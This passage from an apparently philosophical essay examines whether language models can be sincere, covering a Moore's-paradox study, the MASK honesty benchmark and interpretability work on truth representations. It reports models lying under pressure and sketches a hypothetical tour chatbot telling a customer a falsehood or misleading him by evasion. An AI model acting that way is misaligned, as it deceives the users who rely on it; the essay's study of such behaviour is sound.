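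Without reasoning, the listeners accepted between 2 and 34 per cent of the situations that their own speakers had ruled out, depending on the family. With reasoning, the range was 27 to 58 per cent. The opposite error, rejecting the sentence where the speaker would use it, was less common and changed little. Each of the 12 models took the test in two modes, and the listener followed its speaker in every situation in only four of these 24 cases.

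Zheng and colleagues analysed 1,741 pieces of the models' written reasoning, almost half of which mentioned Moore's paradox by name. When Robin's sentence came without context, 70 per cent of the pieces went straight from a rule, such as "sincere assertion implies belief", to rejecting the sentence. In the walkway case, Haiku always cited the rule and based about half of its answers on it, although the context gave Robin's remark a sensible meaning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

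They treat the written reasoning with caution, since it may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Larger models might do better. It would be useful to know how often people fail the same test, because they too can find a sentence odd without being able to say when they would use it.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model understands sincerity, not that it is sincere. All the questions are about Robin, including the ones that test the model "as a speaker". A model could predict what a sincere Robin would say and then tell Tom something false. Con men succeed because they know that people expect speakers to believe what they say. Knowing this rule isn't necessary for sincerity either, since a small child can be sincere without knowing it.

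### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

Testing sincerity itself requires comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attempts this with over 1,000 scenarios that each put a model under some pressure to say something false. The researchers separately ask the model about the same matter without the pressure, and treat that answer as its belief.

Suppose a tour company sells trips to Sydney and instructs a chatbot to describe the city as attractively as possible. A customer asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. The following table shows how a test of this kind would classify some possible answers.

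| Capital named to the customer | Capital named when asked neutrally | Honest? | Accurate belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| None, since it changes the subject | Canberra | Counts as evasion, not lying | Yes |

In the fourth row the chatbot tells the customer the truth by accident, as Pablo did when he named the cemetery.

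Older tests of "truthfulness" miss the second row. These tests usually check whether a model's answers to neutral questions match the facts, according to *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, a post announcing MASK. A model can do well on such a test and still say false things when it has an incentive to. Scale Labs, which publishes a ranking of models on MASK, makes the same criticism of TruthfulQA, a widely used test of this kind.

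*The MASK Benchmark* reports that most of the leading models it tested scored well for truthfulness but often lied under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not necessarily more honest. Fairly simple methods, including changing a model's internal states while it is running, made models more honest.

The scoring is lenient towards evasion. A model that avoids every question scores zero for lying, and *The MASK Benchmark* acknowledges that its test also counts lies of omission as evasion. If the chatbot told the customer that "Australia's most famous city is the natural place to start", leaving him to think that Sydney is the capital, it would not have lied by this measure. Nor would it have lied by Searle and Vanderveken's definition, because it would have asserted nothing that it didn't believe.

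These results give some reason to doubt Gubelmann's claim that chatbots can only function or malfunction. A chatbot that names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked neutrally, but Sydney when it has a tour to sell, hasn't simply got the capital wrong. Gubelmann could reply that the goal of selling the tour belongs to the company, so the chatbot still has no purpose of its own. But an employee can lie on his employer's orders, even though the purpose is his employer's.

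It is less clear that the neutral answer reveals a belief in the sense that Searle and Vanderveken need, because that answer is also something the model says and could be insincere too. We usually assume that people tell the truth when they have no reason not to, and it may be reasonable to assume the same of models. But this is still an assumption about what the test is supposed to measure.

Timing is also a problem, because an assertion is non-defective only if the speaker has the belief when she makes it. The neutral answer comes from a separate conversation, in which the model is given different text. Perhaps the instructions about tours change whatever state the model has about Australia, so that it represents Sydney as the capital while it is talking to the customer. Its answer would then be sincere and false. People can also talk themselves into believing a sales pitch, but we don't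 normally expect them to stop believing it as soon as they leave the shop.

The model might also be playing a part. An actor who says "Sydney is the capital" on stage asserts nothing, so he isn't lying. If a user asks a chatbot to play an ignorant tour guide in a comedy, its false answer isn't a lie either. The tour company's customer, however, doesn't know he is watching a performance. A test of honesty therefore has to use scenarios in which the answer is a real attempt to inform someone, which again raises the question of whether the model makes assertions at all.

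Evidence from inside the model can help with the first two problems. Williams and Bayne describe experiments in which Marks and Tegmark found that, in two LLaMA models, certain patterns of internal activity tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. A researcher could in principle look for such a pattern while a chatbot is talking to the customer, without asking it anything.

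This partly answers Singh's objection that nobody can check what a program believes, at least for people with access to the model. But someone still has to decide whether the pattern is a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann urge caution about such experiments but leave open whether models have belief-like states. They propose four requirements for such a state to count as a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

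Searle and Vanderveken's laws for belief suggest another test. Under these laws, anyone who believes two propositions believes both together, and nobody believes a contradiction. If a chatbot names Canberra when Tom asks for the capital of Australia, but agrees when he asks "Sydney's the capital, isn't it?", its two answers can't both express beliefs it holds at the same time. A model whose answers change easily with the wording of a question would be a poor candidate for having beliefs in their sense. A much better candidate would give the same answer across many wordings and rely on it when planning a trip or correcting a map. This would still not satisfy Searle, who could say that the model only behaves as if it believed Canberra is the capital.
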